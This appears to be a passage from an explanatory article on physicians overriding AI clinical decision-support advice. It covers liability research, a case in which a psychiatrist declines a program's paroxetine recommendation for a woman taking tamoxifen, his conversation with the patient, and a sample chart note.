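The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *JAMA* in 2019 that when a physician and a program disagree, American courts would mainly ask whether the physician met the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. A physician who gives standard care is then fairly safe from liability even if the program correctly recommended something else, but one who departs from it on a program's advice and harms the patient could be held liable. The scholars point out that this encourages physicians to use AI only to confirm what they already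 intended to do.

Jurors may judge differently. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to assess a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose. Participants judged the physician more reasonable for accepting advice to give standard care, but not for rejecting advice to give non-standard care. A physician who overrides a program for good reasons may therefore still have to defend the decision.

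Following the program seems riskier for this psychiatrist than overriding it. If he prescribes paroxetine and the patient's cancer returns, he will have to explain why he ignored a warning on the label. If he prescribes vortioxetine and she doesn't improve, he can document why he chose another first-line drug.

### The decision and the conversation

At the first appointment the psychiatrist rules out paroxetine and prescribes nothing. The patient has no suicidal thoughts, so a delay of a few days is acceptable. With her permission, he calls her sister, who remembers the episode well. It lasted two nights during a house move, and the patient was exhausted afterwards. Nobody thought she was behaving strangely. He concludes that bipolar disorder is unlikely, though he will keep watching for it.

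If the sister had described a week of little sleep, rapid speech and wild spending, he would have discarded the whole list and considered treatments for bipolar depression. He would then have needed a new interaction check, because one of the drugs approved for it in the United States combines olanzapine with fluoxetine, which is also a strong CYP2D6 inhibitor.

At the second appointment he tells the patient that he used a program and that it ranked paroxetine first. This follows the association's position that patients should know when AI is driving clinical decisions. He explains that the program can't really distinguish between the three drugs, and that its ranking didn't account for her tamoxifen. Paroxetine might make the tamoxifen less effective. The evidence is mixed, but she has good alternatives, so there is no reason to take the risk.

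He describes both drugs, explaining that vortioxetine can cause nausea and that venlafaxine can cause withdrawal symptoms and higher blood pressure. When she asks about her chances, he leaves out the 31% and says that perhaps one in four or five people recover fully on the second drug they try, and that many others improve. She chooses vortioxetine, mainly because of her weekend tablets and the lower risk of sexual problems. She also accepts a referral for cognitive behavioural therapy.

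He asks her to keep taking the tamoxifen and to call him if she starts sleeping much less without feeling tired or if her thoughts begin to race. Her sister agrees to watch for the same signs. He will ask about side effects and suicidal thoughts after two weeks and repeat the PHQ-9 after four. If her score is still 14 or higher, he will follow the guideline's four-week rule and consider a higher dose or another drug.

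### The chart note

The note has to let another physician reconstruct the decision, even after the developer has updated the program. If the psychiatrist had accepted the first choice, he would have recorded the same facts and his reason for agreeing, since "program recommended it" isn't a clinical reason.

> **4 December 2026.** The patient is a 46-year-old woman in her third depressive episode who has not responded to 10 weeks of sertraline 150 mg. Her PHQ-9 score is 17, including 3 each for sleep and tiredness, both possibly raised by hot flashes. The record contains a saved copy of the screen from the decision support program (version 3.2, run 1 December 2026). The medicines field was blank. I added tamoxifen, and the output did not change; the program does not check interactions. It estimated the chance of remission at 8 weeks as 34% with paroxetine, 33% with venlafaxine and 31% with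 vortioxetine, differences that are within the margin of error. I overrode the first choice because paroxetine strongly inhibits CYP2D6 and may reduce the effect of tamoxifen, which her oncologist plans to continue for at least 3 more years. The label advises considering an alternative. She had possible hypomania in her twenties, but her sister describes 2 nights of short sleep, then exhaustion, with no change in behaviour. With no known family history either, bipolar disorder is unlikely. She will start vortioxetine 10 mg daily, which she preferred to venlafaxine because she misses doses and wants to avoid sexual problems. She will continue tamoxifen, and I referred her for CBT. We discussed the use of the program, alternatives, side effects, suicidal thoughts and warning signs of hypomania. I will review side effects and safety at 2 weeks and repeat the PHQ-9 at 4 weeks. I reported the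 missing tamoxifen warning to the developer and the clinic's software lead.
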